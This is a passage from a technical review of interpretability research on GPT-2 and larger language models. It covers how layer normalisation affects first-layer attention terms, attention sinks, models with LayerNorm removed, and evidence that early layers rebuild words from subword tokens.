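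*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. It splits the query and key parameters into smaller components and writes the attention score as a sum of interactions between them. The static interaction between one pair of components is strong at short distances and weak or negative further away, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. The paper tests this by removing the pair's contribution from the scores on actual prompts. The interaction is spread over several heads, so testing each head separately, as in GPT-2, could miss part of such a mechanism.

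## Layer normalisation and the approximate separation of position from content

Because the divisor $\sigma$ depends on both the token and its position, none of the six terms depends on position alone or on tokens alone. For example, $T^{p}$ for position 499 changes with the token there, and $T^{e}$ for "_sap" differs between positions 0 and 499. The six terms still add up exactly to the score, but calling some of them position effects and others token effects assumes that $\sigma$ is nearly constant.

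### How much the divisor varies

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance:

$$\sigma(e+p)^2 = \sigma(e)^2 + \sigma(p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,p)$$

The covariance is zero if the two vectors are perpendicular after subtracting each one's coordinate mean, and in GPT-2 small they nearly are. Gibson found cosine similarities between token and position embeddings below 0.15 at every position. Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariance is on average 46 times smaller than the variance of a token embedding, so twice the covariance is only about 4 per cent of that variance.

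Token and position therefore contribute to $\sigma^2$ almost separately. The position's contribution is nearly the same for most positions, so differences in $\sigma$ come mainly from the tokens. Gibson found that, with the position fixed, the length of $e + p$, which is proportional to $\sigma$, varies by about 20 per cent in either direction from token to token. Rare tokens tend to have larger values. Kamoda and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding.

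The effect of a 20 per cent variation in $\sigma_j$ depends on the size of the positional terms. Suppose the two positional terms for some context position sum to −40 when $\sigma_j$ is average. They sum to −33 if the token there has a $\sigma_j$ 20 per cent above average, and to −50 if it is 20 per cent below. This gap of 17 changes the attention weight by a factor of about 8. If the terms summed to −4, the same variation would change the weight by a factor of only 1.2.

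Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, but adding one to every numerator generally does not, because each numerator has its own divisor. If the numerators are all negative, dividing by a larger $\sigma_j$ makes the score less negative, which favours rare tokens. In head 1, $T^{pp}$ lies between −40 and 0 at most positions, so it favours rare tokens even though its numerator contains no token embedding. Kamoda and colleagues show how much $T^{pp}$ varies with the choice of token by plotting it three times, using the average, largest and smallest $\sigma_j$ across the vocabulary at each position.

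For the token terms, the division removes most of the effect of an embedding's length. When Kamoda and colleagues divided each token embedding by its standard deviation, the variance of the lengths fell from 0.19 to 0.00. But $T^{e}$ in head 7 still favours rare tokens, so the direction of an embedding must also contain information about how common the token is.

### The first and last positions

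Two entries in the position table are exceptions. Kamoda and colleagues found that the variance of the position embedding is exceptionally high at position 0 and very low at position 1,023.

Kamoda and colleagues use the first exception to explain why tokens attend to the start of a text. Without normalisation, the score for position 0 would be negative, and dividing it by a large $\sigma$ brings it closer to zero. In an invented example, the numerators for positions 0 and 1 are both −8, while $\sigma$ is 4 at position 0 and 1 at position 1, so the scores are −2 and −8. If scores are divided by 8 before the softmax, position 0 gets about twice the attention weight of position 1. With numerators of −40, the scores would be −10 and −40, and position 0 would get about 43 times the weight. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule that amplifies attention only when the context position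 is the first.

The example holds the numerator fixed, but the numerator also depends on the length of $p_0$. Suppose that a token embedding and an ordinary position embedding each contribute half of a $\sigma^2$ of 1. Shortening $p_0$ to ordinary length without changing its direction would reduce $\sigma$ from 4 to 1 and change the numerator from −8 to about −1.4. The score would then be about −1.4, slightly higher than before. A large variance alone therefore does not raise the score of position 0. The score also depends on the direction of $p_0$, which determines how negative the numerator is at a given length.

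The large $\sigma$ also shrinks the token terms of whatever token comes first. If a text begins with "_sap" and "iens", a $T^{ee}$ that would be 30 in the middle of a text is only 7.5, because the divisor is four times as large. The identity of the first token should therefore have little influence on how much attention it gets.

Position 0 can lose its advantage. For a current token at position 500, Kamoda and colleagues found that the softmax over the two positional terms suppresses the first position in heads 1 and 7, because the rise in $T^{p}$ gives nearby tokens higher scores. The advantage of position 0 should therefore be strongest near the beginning of a text.

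Position 1,023 looks undertrained. Before normalisation, the $T^{pp}$ curves for current positions 1,019 to 1,022 largely coincide, while the curve for 1,023 is flat and close to zero. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the model was never trained to predict a token after the last position. No earlier position can attend to position 1,023, so in that case its embedding would never have affected the training loss and would have stayed near its small random starting values.

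### Attention sinks in later layers

An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that attracts a disproportionate share of attention whatever its content. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token provides useful information, and weight placed on a sink does little harm. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2 medium, where the first token's value vector is 19.4 times smaller than the average, so attention to that token adds little to the residual stream.

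Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, explain the sink in the fourth to eleventh layers of GPT-2 small. They start from the product of the query bias with the key, the later-layer counterpart of the self-assertion terms. They found this product to be far larger at the first position than anywhere else.

They trace this to what the first layer's MLP does with $p_0$. Adding the MLP's output for $p_0$ alone to $p_0$ gives a vector that depends only on the parameters. Three of its 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In later layers, the product of the query bias and the key matrix is also especially large at these coordinates, so the first position gets a high score from every current token.

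This vector closely matches the position embedding's contribution at the first position. Its cosine similarity with the change that $p_0$ causes is above 0.99 when the comparison includes only the MLP, and the median is 0.76 when it also includes the first layer's attention and normalisation.

To test the explanation, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one component at a time and ran the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from natural language, mathematics problems and code. They measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first position.

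| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Token embedding at the first position set to zero | 56.1% |
| First position embedding replaced by the second | 1.7% |
| All position embeddings removed | 9.9% |
| All query biases set to zero | 25.1% |
| All MLPs skipped | 28.3% |
| MLP-transformed position signals of the first two positions swapped | 3.5% |
| Raw position embeddings swapped at the same point | 55.7% |
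| Three largest coordinates removed from the key matrices | 36.7% |
| Three random coordinates removed from the key matrices | 56.3% |

The sink depends heavily on the first token's position embedding $p_0$ and hardly at all on the token's identity. This fits both explanations, because replacing $p_0$ removes its unusual variance as well as the vector that the MLP makes from it. Swapping the MLP-transformed signals distinguishes them better. This swap changes the output of the first layer's MLP, after that layer's attention has run, and the sink almost vanishes. The high first-layer score of position 0 is therefore not enough to produce the sinks in later layers. The two explanations are best read as describing effects in different layers that both originate in $p_0$.

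Removing the query biases leaves almost half of the attention in place, so other components must contribute, but Ran-Milo and colleagues do not identify them. Their explanation also does not apply to language models in general, because other researchers have found sinks in models without query biases, in models without MLPs and in models without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

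### A key that separates content from position

For ordinary positions, the problem is milder, and Gibson deals with it by approximating the key. With $i$ for the current position and $j$ for the context position, he replaces the exact key by a sum of two parts:

$$\frac{(e_j+p_j)\,\tilde W^K}{\sigma(e_j+p_j)} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{(e_j+p_i)\,\tilde W^K}{\sigma(e_j+p_i)}}_{E_{i,j}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(p_j-p_i)\,\tilde W^K}{\sqrt{\sigma(p_j)^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{mid}}^2}}}_{P_{i,j}}$$

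Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the range of $\sigma(e)$ over the vocabulary. The content part $E$ is the key that the context token would have if it were at the current position. The position part $P$ corrects for the token's actual position and contains no token embedding. If the three divisors were equal, $p_i$ would cancel and the formula would be exact. It is also exact when $j = i$, because $P$ is then zero.

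The divisor in $E$ is based on the assumption that $\sigma(e_j + p)$ barely changes when the token moves from one position to another, which is nearly true for neighbouring positions. The divisor in $P$ is based on the assumption that token and position embeddings are perpendicular and that every token has the same variance. It can therefore be wrong by about 20 per cent, which causes an error in the score proportional to the numerator.

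This is why Gibson adds and subtracts the position embedding of the current token. The numerator $p_j - p_i$ is small for nearby tokens, so a 20 per cent error in its divisor causes only a small error for them. Accuracy matters most for these tokens because most first-layer heads give the majority of their attention to the last 50 or so tokens.

In an invented example, the product of the query with the position numerator is −41 at position 499 and −40 at position 500, the current position. The token at position 499 is rare and has a $\sigma$ of 1.2, while the average is 1. The true contribution of position 499 to the score is −41/1.2, or −34.2. Dividing by the average $\sigma$ instead would give −41, making the attention weight before normalisation too low by a factor of 2.3. In Gibson's version, the content part contains −40/1.2 and the position part contains −1, for a total of −34.3, so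 the weight is wrong by only about 2 per cent.

The approximation should be worst at position 0, where the actual divisor is much larger than the one $E$ uses, which comes from an ordinary position. The content part therefore overstates the effect of the first token's identity.

### The positional kernel and the content factor

The query needs no approximation, because $i$ and the current token determine it completely. Taking its dot product with the two parts of the key and applying the exponential gives the positional kernel $\kappa$ and the content factor $g$:

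$$\kappa_{i,j} = \underset{j\le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\!\left(\frac{q_i P_{i,j}^{\top}}{8}\right), \qquad g_{i,j} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i E_{i,j}^{\top}}{8}\right)$$

The approximate attention weight is again $\kappa_{i,j}\,g_{i,j}$ divided by the sum of these products over all context positions.

Gibson checked the result by comparing approximate and true attention weights on 100 texts from OpenWebText. The total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, was typically about 0.05. This means that about 5 per cent of the attention would have to move to turn one set of weights into the other. That error is small for a neuron that adds up contributions from hundreds of tokens, but it would be large for a single pair if most of it fell on "_sap". The test covers only six heads, not including heads 1 and 7.

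Gibson found three types of kernel in the first layer. Local kernels concentrate on nearby positions, slowly decaying kernels spread attention broadly but still favour recent tokens, and uniform kernels give all positions about the same weight. The kernels tend to keep their shape when the current token moves, so a kernel computed at position 500 also describes the head at most other positions. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have slowly decaying kernels. Heads 3, 4 and 7, which attend mainly to the last five tokens in practice, presumably have local kernels.

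### Stable denominators

Because the kernel sums to 1, the denominator of the approximate attention weight is a weighted average of content factors. If the context tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the usual rule for averages would give its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_j \kappa_{i,j}\,g_{i,j}\Bigr) = \mathrm{Var}(g)\sum_j \kappa_{i,j}^2$$

If the kernel is spread evenly over 500 tokens, the last sum is 1/500, so the denominator's standard deviation is 4.5 per cent of a single content factor's. If the kernel covers only about five tokens, as head 7's probably does, the figure is 45 per cent.

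Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson measured the denominators on actual texts, always with "the" as the current token. Within a text, they were moderately stable from position to position. Across 1,000 texts, they clustered around a common value in all six heads, more tightly in some than in others. The value can still depend on the type of text. In head 2, for example, the denominators for a Java program stayed clearly different from those for the prose.

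### A linear summary of the surrounding text

Stable denominators make it possible to treat the six heads as one. With the denominators from the calibration text in place, Gibson replaces the six kernels with their median and holds the scale of the normalisation before the MLP fixed. He also ignores how the value vectors vary with position. The heads' combined input to neuron $m$ of the first layer's MLP is then approximately

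$$\sum_{j=0}^{i}\kappa_j\,f_m(\mathrm{ID}_j)$$

where $f_m$ assigns one fixed number to each vocabulary entry. Each context token contributes its number, weighted by how far back it is. The sum amounts to a weighted word count, and apart from the slow decay with distance, word order makes no difference to it.

To find neurons that respond to context, Gibson calculated the contribution $f_m$ of each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries to each neuron and kept the neuron if the twentieth largest contribution exceeded 5.0. Using the twentieth largest means that a few outlier tokens are not enough to qualify a neuron. Most of the neurons above the threshold correspond to recognisable subjects such as astronomy, programming or law enforcement, but some respond mainly to glitch tokens, which are odd vocabulary entries that are not normal words.

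Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "behaviour" raise its input, and "favor", "center" and "behavior" lower it. The token "recogn" raises the input while "recognize" lowers it, presumably because GPT-2 has a single token for the American spelling and splits "recognise" into pieces. The neuron responds to more than spelling, since "London" and "BBC" also raise its input, and "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. It was among the neurons that were not active on the calibration text.

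Gibson compared the approximation with the six heads' true contribution on 1,000 texts. For the median context-sensitive neuron, the correlation was 0.9485, and the approximation left 14.26 per cent of the variance unexplained. The squared correlation is 0.90, so rescaling and shifting the predictions would leave only about 10 per cent unexplained. The other 4 percentage points or so come from predictions that are consistently too high or too low. Gibson noticed this bias but had no explanation for it.

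Neuron 1710 responds to religious texts, and on the Bible the approximation systematically underestimates the heads' contribution. The Bible has an unusual density of stopwords, so denominators taken from an ordinary calibration text are a poor match. Gibson suggests calibrating on text from the same domain or sorting texts into groups with similar denominators, but both remedies require more text. The test used only "the" as the current token, so the accuracy for other current tokens, including fragments such as "iens", is unknown.

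### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Changing the model avoids the approximation. In ALiBi, position never enters the vectors that the first layer normalises, so the kernel follows directly from the distance penalty, as Gibson points out. Rotary encoding also keeps position out of the input vectors but causes other difficulties. The equivalent change to GPT-2 is to replace $\sigma$ with a constant.

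Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 small. He relied on the observation that $\sigma$ varies little between inputs, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, which mark where documents begin or end. Replacing $\sigma$ with its average in all layers at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing it one layer at a time, with further training in between, worked. The first position and end-of-text tokens had their own constant until late in the process. The procedure used about 500 million tokens of text and took two hours on one GPU.

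The resulting model predicts text slightly less well. On OpenWebText, the best version had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same additional training but kept its normalisation. On the Pile, another collection of texts, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is roughly equivalent to having a fifth fewer parameters.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, adding a training penalty that keeps $\sigma$ similar across positions. On OpenWebText, removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.067 for the small model and 0.025 for the largest, again compared with equally trained models that kept it. Longer training did not close the gap. The models without normalisation were also overconfident, and the largest had such high loss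 on a few sequences in the Pile that its average loss rose to 130, although its median loss barely changed.

In these models the divisor is constant, so the six-term split separates position from tokens. Moving a vector $c$ from one embedding table to the other can still change individual terms, but it does not change how much the total due to the context token, or the total due to the context position, differs between context positions.

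The models also provide evidence about attention sinks. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's internal vector normally grows to several times the length of the others, rising from about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer. Baroni and colleagues found that without normalisation its length stays between about 300 and 500. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent. Most sinks therefore do not need a large $\sigma$ at the first position, at least after the model has adapted. However, the additional training may have replaced one mechanism with another. The figure also covers all layers, so it doesn't directly test the explanation for the first layer.

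A constant $\sigma$ can be a much worse approximation elsewhere in the model. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the next-token prediction by removing its output while holding the final normalisation's $\sigma$ fixed. When Baroni and colleagues let $\sigma$ change after the removal, they found that the estimates for GPT-2 small were wrong by 49 per cent of the average effect. In the model without normalisation, the error was zero. The removal test that Kamoda and colleagues applied to the six terms makes the same simplification, since it subtracts a term such as $T^{ee}$ but leaves the token embeddings in the divisors. The test therefore measures what a term adds to the score, which is less than the full effect of the embeddings in it.

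Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues computed the six terms for their models. Computing them for the small model would show whether "_sap" still ranks first for "iens" in head 7, and whether $T^{p}$ still rises with position when tokens can no longer affect it. If both patterns hold, that would be good evidence that they do not depend on $\sigma$, but a negative result would be harder to interpret because Baroni and colleagues caution that their models are internally similar, but not identical, to the originals.

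## Evidence that early layers rebuild words from subword tokens

The six terms determine how much "iens" attends to "_sap" in GPT-2's first layer, but not whether the model then builds a representation of "sapiens". Evidence that models build such representations comes from experiments that run them on text and examine their internal vectors. Most of these experiments used models much larger than GPT-2 small.

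### What counts as detokenization

A model detokenizes a group of tokens if its early layers produce, at the position of the last token, a vector that represents the whole word or name. Later layers can then use this vector much as they use the vector of a single-token word. A vector that stores "_sap" and "iens" as two separate items does not count as detokenization, even though it contains everything needed to rebuild "sapiens".

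Three other processes are easy to mistake for detokenization. A split word, a two-word name and an ordinary phrase show the differences:

| | "sapiens" | "Michael Jackson" | "of the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | at "_sap", "iens" is likely | at "_Michael", "_Jackson" is likely | at "_of", "_the" is likely |
| Attending to the previous token | from "iens" to "_sap" | from "_Jackson" to "_Michael" | from "_the" to "_of" |
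| Detokenization | at "iens", a vector for the word | at "_Jackson", a vector for this person | nothing to rebuild |
| Recalling facts | the word is part of our species' name | he was a singer | none |

Detokenization differs from next-token prediction, which happens one position earlier, before the model has received the rest of the word. Attention to the previous token can supply the earlier part of the word, but it doesn't by itself show detokenization, because it also occurs in "of the", where the two words have no joint meaning. Fact recall comes after detokenization, since a model must tell Michael Jackson from Peter Jackson before it can retrieve anything about the singer. The two steps are hard to separate in practice because both happen at the "_Jackson" token.

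### From single neurons to a stage of processing

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained language models with a new MLP activation function that made it easier to see what individual neurons respond to. In early layers, they found neurons that respond to the last token of a multi-token word, including one that is active at "ing" when the preceding token is "Trend". In late layers, they found neurons that help turn words back into tokens. One is active at "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. They introduced the terms de-tokenization for the early process and re-tokenization for the late one.

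This evidence was preliminary. Elhage and colleagues chose examples from an exploration they did not intend to be systematic, and they judged neurons mainly by the texts that activated them most. They later added a warning that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the strongest activations can be misleading. They searched for compound-word neurons in seven Pythia models, which have standard activation functions and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their 21 test cases were word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different together than apart. They trained classifiers on very few neurons to distinguish each compound from pairs that contained only one of its words, so a neuron that responded to "security" after any word would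 fail.

Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, they also responded to large numbers of unrelated token sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

A group of such neurons can still identify a compound. Suppose three neurons each respond with strength 1 to "social security" and to a thousand other pairs, and no other pair activates more than one of them. Their sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. This method suits token pairs because only one pair can end at each position, so the neurons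 never have to represent two pairs at once. Combining neurons this way lets a layer cover far more pairs than it has neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

The parameters provide some support for the idea that early layers rebuild words. In an idealised version of this scheme, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so they activate only when several inputs coincide. In all seven Pythia models, the early layers show this pattern much more clearly than the later layers. However, neurons that detect other rare combinations of inputs would also fit the pattern, so it doesn't show that these neurons detect words.

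In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave models a subject and a relation, as in "Michael Jackson was born in", and intervened on the attention between positions to trace how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. They found that early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token, and that attention heads then extract the requested attribute. This recall of facts begins in early layers, at the same position as detokenization. A classifier that tells the two Jacksons apart at "_Jackson" could therefore be detecting recalled facts, such as that one is a singer and the other a film director.

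Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, combined such findings into a four-stage hypothesis. A model first detokenizes, then builds more abstract features, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction by removing what is no longer useful. They developed the hypothesis from experiments in which they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy after most of these changes, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic.

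They also predicted that if early layers combine neighbouring tokens, attention to the previous five tokens should be highest there. Their measurements agreed.

Neither result is specific to detokenization. Deleting the first layer also harms the processing of single-token words. Lad and colleagues interpret this layer as an extension of the embedding and think tokens are merged just after it. Attention to the last five tokens can result from position alone, as the rising $T^{p}$ in GPT-2's first layer shows. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

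### Reading whole words at the last subword

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested detokenization on thousands of words, using four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They report most results for Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. This model has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and uses rotary position encoding, so its layer numbers do not carry over to GPT-2.

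The first experiment tested whether the model's internal vectors differ between words and nonwords. It used 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words while roughly preserving where in a word each token tends to occur. For each layer, a classifier compared the vector at a word's last token with the four most similar vectors in its training set. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent in layer 13.

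The classifier might only have detected tokens that often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far also belong together but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61 per cent. This result weakens that explanation but does not rule it out. A three-token nonword contains one random pairing by its second token and two by its third, so even a classifier that only detected unusual token pairs would do better at the last token.

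Kaplan and colleagues ran a more direct test on words that have their own vocabulary entry. They split each word into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of the original text. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary and recorded whether the best match was the original word. From about layer 8, the original word was usually the best match. The share of words matched correctly peaked at more than 80 per cent around layer 15, and 93.2 per cent were matched correctly in at least one layer.

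This comparison is a variant of the logit lens, which usually compares internal vectors with the output embeddings to see which next token a model is starting to predict. Kaplan and colleagues used the input embeddings instead because they were looking for the current word. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so the same test on GPT-2 could not separate the current word from the next token as well. Removing the surrounding text, which might also reveal the word, lowered the success rate only slightly.

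The process also tolerates spelling mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues misspelled words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by deleting or inserting one, which usually makes the tokenizer split the word in an unfamiliar way. The vector at the last token still matched the correctly spelled word about 40 per cent of the time in the best layers, and 66 per cent of the words matched in at least one layer. A fixed list of common token pairs would be very unlikely to produce these matches, because most misspellings create rare pairs.

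Words that are normally split, such as "sapiens" in GPT-2, have no embedding of their own to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a new prompt and has the model put it into words. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the vector from its last token. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64 per cent of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can rebuild.

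Patchscopes cannot distinguish a rebuilt word from a list of its pieces. If the vector at "iens" contained "_sap" and "iens" separately, the model might copy them out in order. The artificial splits are better evidence on this point, since there is no obvious reason why a vector that stored "ca" and "ts" separately would resemble the embedding of "cats".

Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention, with a control that the comparison at position 500 in GPT-2 lacked. For 5,571 two-token words, they compared the attention the second token gives the first with the attention single-token words give whatever precedes them. Both were high in the first two or three layers, but attention within split words was considerably higher. In later layers, attention within split words was lower than the attention single-token words gave their predecessors. A general preference for the previous token cannot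 explain this difference. A preference for common token pairs could explain the early difference, but not why attention within split words later falls below the level for unrelated neighbours.

### Where information about the pieces disappears

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the pieces of a word become harder to decode, which might happen if the model replaces them with a representation of the whole word. They had started from the opposite idea, that the vector at "_Wars" might store "_Star" for later layers to use.

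Each linear classifier took an internal vector from one layer of Llama-2-7b or Llama-3-8b and predicted the token at one position, from three before the current token to one after it. The classifiers were trained on 428,000 tokens of varied text, then tested on prompts about known subjects that the model completed correctly. There were 5,063 such prompts for Llama-2-7b.

At most positions, the current and previous tokens remained fairly easy to decode in early layers, but accuracy for both fell sharply at the last token of a subject and at the end of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. Feucht and colleagues call the effect token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that forms the word.

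Several checks support this interpretation. The drop is much weaker or absent at the first and middle tokens of a subject, so it is not explained by the classifiers performing poorly on tokens that occur in names. Single-token subjects also keep information about the preceding token at rates near 100 per cent, so the drop depends on having several tokens to combine. Sequences from subjects and from other text were about equally rare in the classifiers' training data, so the drop is not due to subjects having far fewer training examples.

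"Erasure" may still be too strong a word. A linear classifier finds information only if it lies in the same directions at most positions, so a model could keep "_sap" in a different form at the end of a word. The Patchscopes results suggest that something like this happens. Llama2-7B can often write out all the pieces of a word from the vector at its last token, even in layers where those pieces are already becoming harder to decode. The vector may now represent the whole word, which late layers can spell out again, as the re-tokenization neurons in *Softmax Linear Units* do. That would explain both findings.

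Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens. They measure how far the probability that a classifier gives to the true token drops between layers 1 and 9. Each position in the sequence contributes two drops, for the tokens one and two places back, and the last position contributes another for its own token. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

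where $D_{\text{own}}$ is the sum of the drops for tokens in the sequence and $D_{\text{before}}$ is the sum for tokens before it. A sequence scores highly when information about its own tokens disappears and information about earlier tokens does not.

In an invented example, the probability at "iens" falls by 0.8 for "iens" itself, by 0.9 for "_sap" and by 0.2 for the token before the word. At "_sap", it falls by 0.1 for that same preceding token and not at all for the one before it. The score is (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.28.

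Feucht and colleagues list a model's implicit vocabulary by scoring every possible sequence in a document, keeping the highest-scoring ones that do not overlap, and averaging the scores of sequences that occur more than once. This produced 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b from 500 Wikipedia articles. The Llama-2-7b list includes "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" and "intermittently".

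The lists are poor vocabularies. Only 44.9 per cent of the Llama-2-7b sequences were multi-token words or names, and they covered less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, whose tokenizer has four times as many entries, the share was 5 per cent. Many of its sequences are phrases, such as "by per capita income". In an article about a swimmer, the highest-scoring sequence was "After the Games she commented", with the surrounding punctuation. Either the model treats such phrases as units, or the score responds to something else. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reference list to determine which.

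A high score can partly reflect what happens to the context before a word. In the published formula, only two drops within a two-token word can raise the score, and each is at most 1, so together they contribute no more than 0.4. Yet "storm", which has two tokens, scores 0.72 for Llama-2-7b on another collection of text. By that formula, the rest must come from earlier tokens that became easier to decode between layers 1 and 9. The comparison between word endings and other positions does not use the score, so it is the better evidence for erasure.

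### Whether the model uses the rebuilt word

In most of these experiments, the model may not use the information that researchers decode, a general weakness of probing that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge for their own classifiers. Patchscopes gives somewhat stronger evidence because the model itself does the decoding, but researchers first have to move a vector from a middle layer to the input, which never happens in normal use.

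To test whether the model uses MLP outputs to rebuild words, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. These outputs came from about 5 per cent of the layers. The share of words that could be decoded fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference. The test is partly circular, because it uses the same kind of comparison with the vocabulary to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the result.

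A second test avoids that problem by measuring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama2-7B for the capitals of countries and split each country's name into two tokens:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name left whole | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs matching the country's name removed | 41% |

Answering requires identifying the country, so the fall from 74 to 41 per cent is good evidence that the model uses the rebuilt name. However, the control equates only the number of outputs removed, and the outputs that match the name could also be larger than average or contain facts about the country. The test covers only names with their own vocabulary entry. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies split words more generally and reports causal interventions that place detokenization mainly in the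 early layers of every architecture tested.

Kaplan and colleagues tested rebuilt words by adding them to Llama2-7B's vocabulary. For each multi-token word that the model could repeat, they took the vector from the earliest layer where this worked, mapped it to the input and output embedding spaces, and added the results as a new vocabulary entry. They then briefly trained the new entries, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2 per cent before. When the new entries started from the average of the embeddings of each word's tokens instead, accuracy was 47.3 per cent. On Arabic text, accuracy was 53.2 per cent with the rebuilt words, compared with 53.5 per cent before and 21.1 per cent with the averaged embeddings.

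Both kinds of entry went through the same adjustment, so the difference comes from the starting vectors. The vector at the last token must therefore contain information about the word that the average of its pieces does not, in a form the model can use as input. The larger vocabulary also shortened the texts by 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended this method to languages whose words tokenizers split into many pieces. The tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of open models, needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia as for the same text in English, although both have similar numbers of characters. Kaplan and colleagues had added only whole words from a sample of text, which limits how many entries a small sample can provide. Mehta and colleagues therefore tested whether models also rebuild parts of words.

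Mehta and colleagues found that models tend to assemble prefixes first. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes recovers "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at "la" in the fifth. They saw this order in several languages, including English and Gujarati, and call the process subword detokenization.

The order does not prove that the model builds "Layla" out of "Lay". The causal mask lets the position of "ay" access only "L" and "ay", so "Lay" is the longest part of the word that could appear there. The position of "la" might use this prefix or collect "L" and "ay" separately. Blocking attention from "la" to "ay" after the first layer, while leaving attention to "L" intact, would help distinguish these possibilities.

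If models build words up from prefixes, the first-layer terms describe only the start of that process for words of three or more tokens. In GPT-2's first layer, the key at "ay" would contain only that token and its position, so $T^{ee}$ could favour "ay" but not the prefix "Lay". Attention could favour the prefix only from the second layer on, after "ay" has received information about "L".

Mehta and colleagues built FragMend on this finding. The method adds rebuilt word parts as well as whole words to the vocabulary. From 1,000 training sequences, it found two to three times as many new entries as using whole words alone. A part such as "the" can occur in both "they" and "either", and each occurrence gives a different vector. In a Gujarati reading test, 55.0 per cent of answers were correct when the method used the vector from the word where decoding succeeded in the earliest layer, compared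 with 50.1 per cent when it averaged all the vectors. Discarding entries shorter than three characters raised these figures to 68.2 and 65.4 per cent.

The method does poorly in languages the model does not officially support. In Amharic, the score stayed between 44.7 and 47.7 per cent whichever version Mehta and colleagues used. They attribute this to weaker internal vectors for languages the model was not explicitly trained on. For most languages in Latin script, whose words the tokenizer splits less, averaging the embeddings of the pieces worked better than using rebuilt words.

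## What attention and the feed-forward layers each contribute to rebuilding a word

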